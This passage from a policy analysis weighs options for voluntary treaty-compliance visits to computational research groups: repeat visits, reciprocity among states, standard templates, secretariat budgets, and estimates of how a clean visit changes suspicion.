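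A second visit would not be independent of the first, because a system across town that the team missed in March will probably still be across town in October. If the visits were independent, only 64% of violators would pass both (0.8 × 0.8), along with about 90% of compliant groups, and suspicion would fall to 3.6%. The table uses a much smaller gain.

A peer review exercise provides only a snapshot, as Espona notes, so a return visit is more useful for seeing change. The team could ask what had happened to the designs it saw on the first visit. The violating group would also have to keep three people's teaching careers going for another year, with new courses and new colleagues.

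**Reciprocity.** A promise to host a return visit might persuade more states to take part, since a ministry can more easily defend opening its own group if it gets to see a neighbour's, but it would not help the team find anything at this group. Stiefel and colleagues suggest that a small coalition of willing states, including countries from the Global South, could review one another. However, visitors may not press difficult questions if they expect the host's experts to review their own group later.

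**A standard template.** Espona thinks a few like-minded states could start using the suggested templates before everyone agrees on them. At a computational group, a template would mainly help innocent hosts, who would know a year ahead which logs to keep. Violators would know too, but the trial's six questions are not hard to guess even without a template. A template would also let other governments compare visits and notice when a host had left something out.

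Under the Working Group's draft, the states that organise voluntary visits would pay for them. The treaty's secretariat could not run many visits itself on its annual budget of about $2.1 million, which Stiefel and colleagues want to raise to $10 million. The basic trial visit takes 18 working days on site, not counting preparation or travel.

Organisers who can afford only one improvement should get third-party records. If they can afford a second, they should add the contract laboratory, which would bring the total to about 26 working days. If the two checks caught violators independently of each other, about 49% of violators would still pass, and a clean visit would lower suspicion from 5% to about 2.7%.
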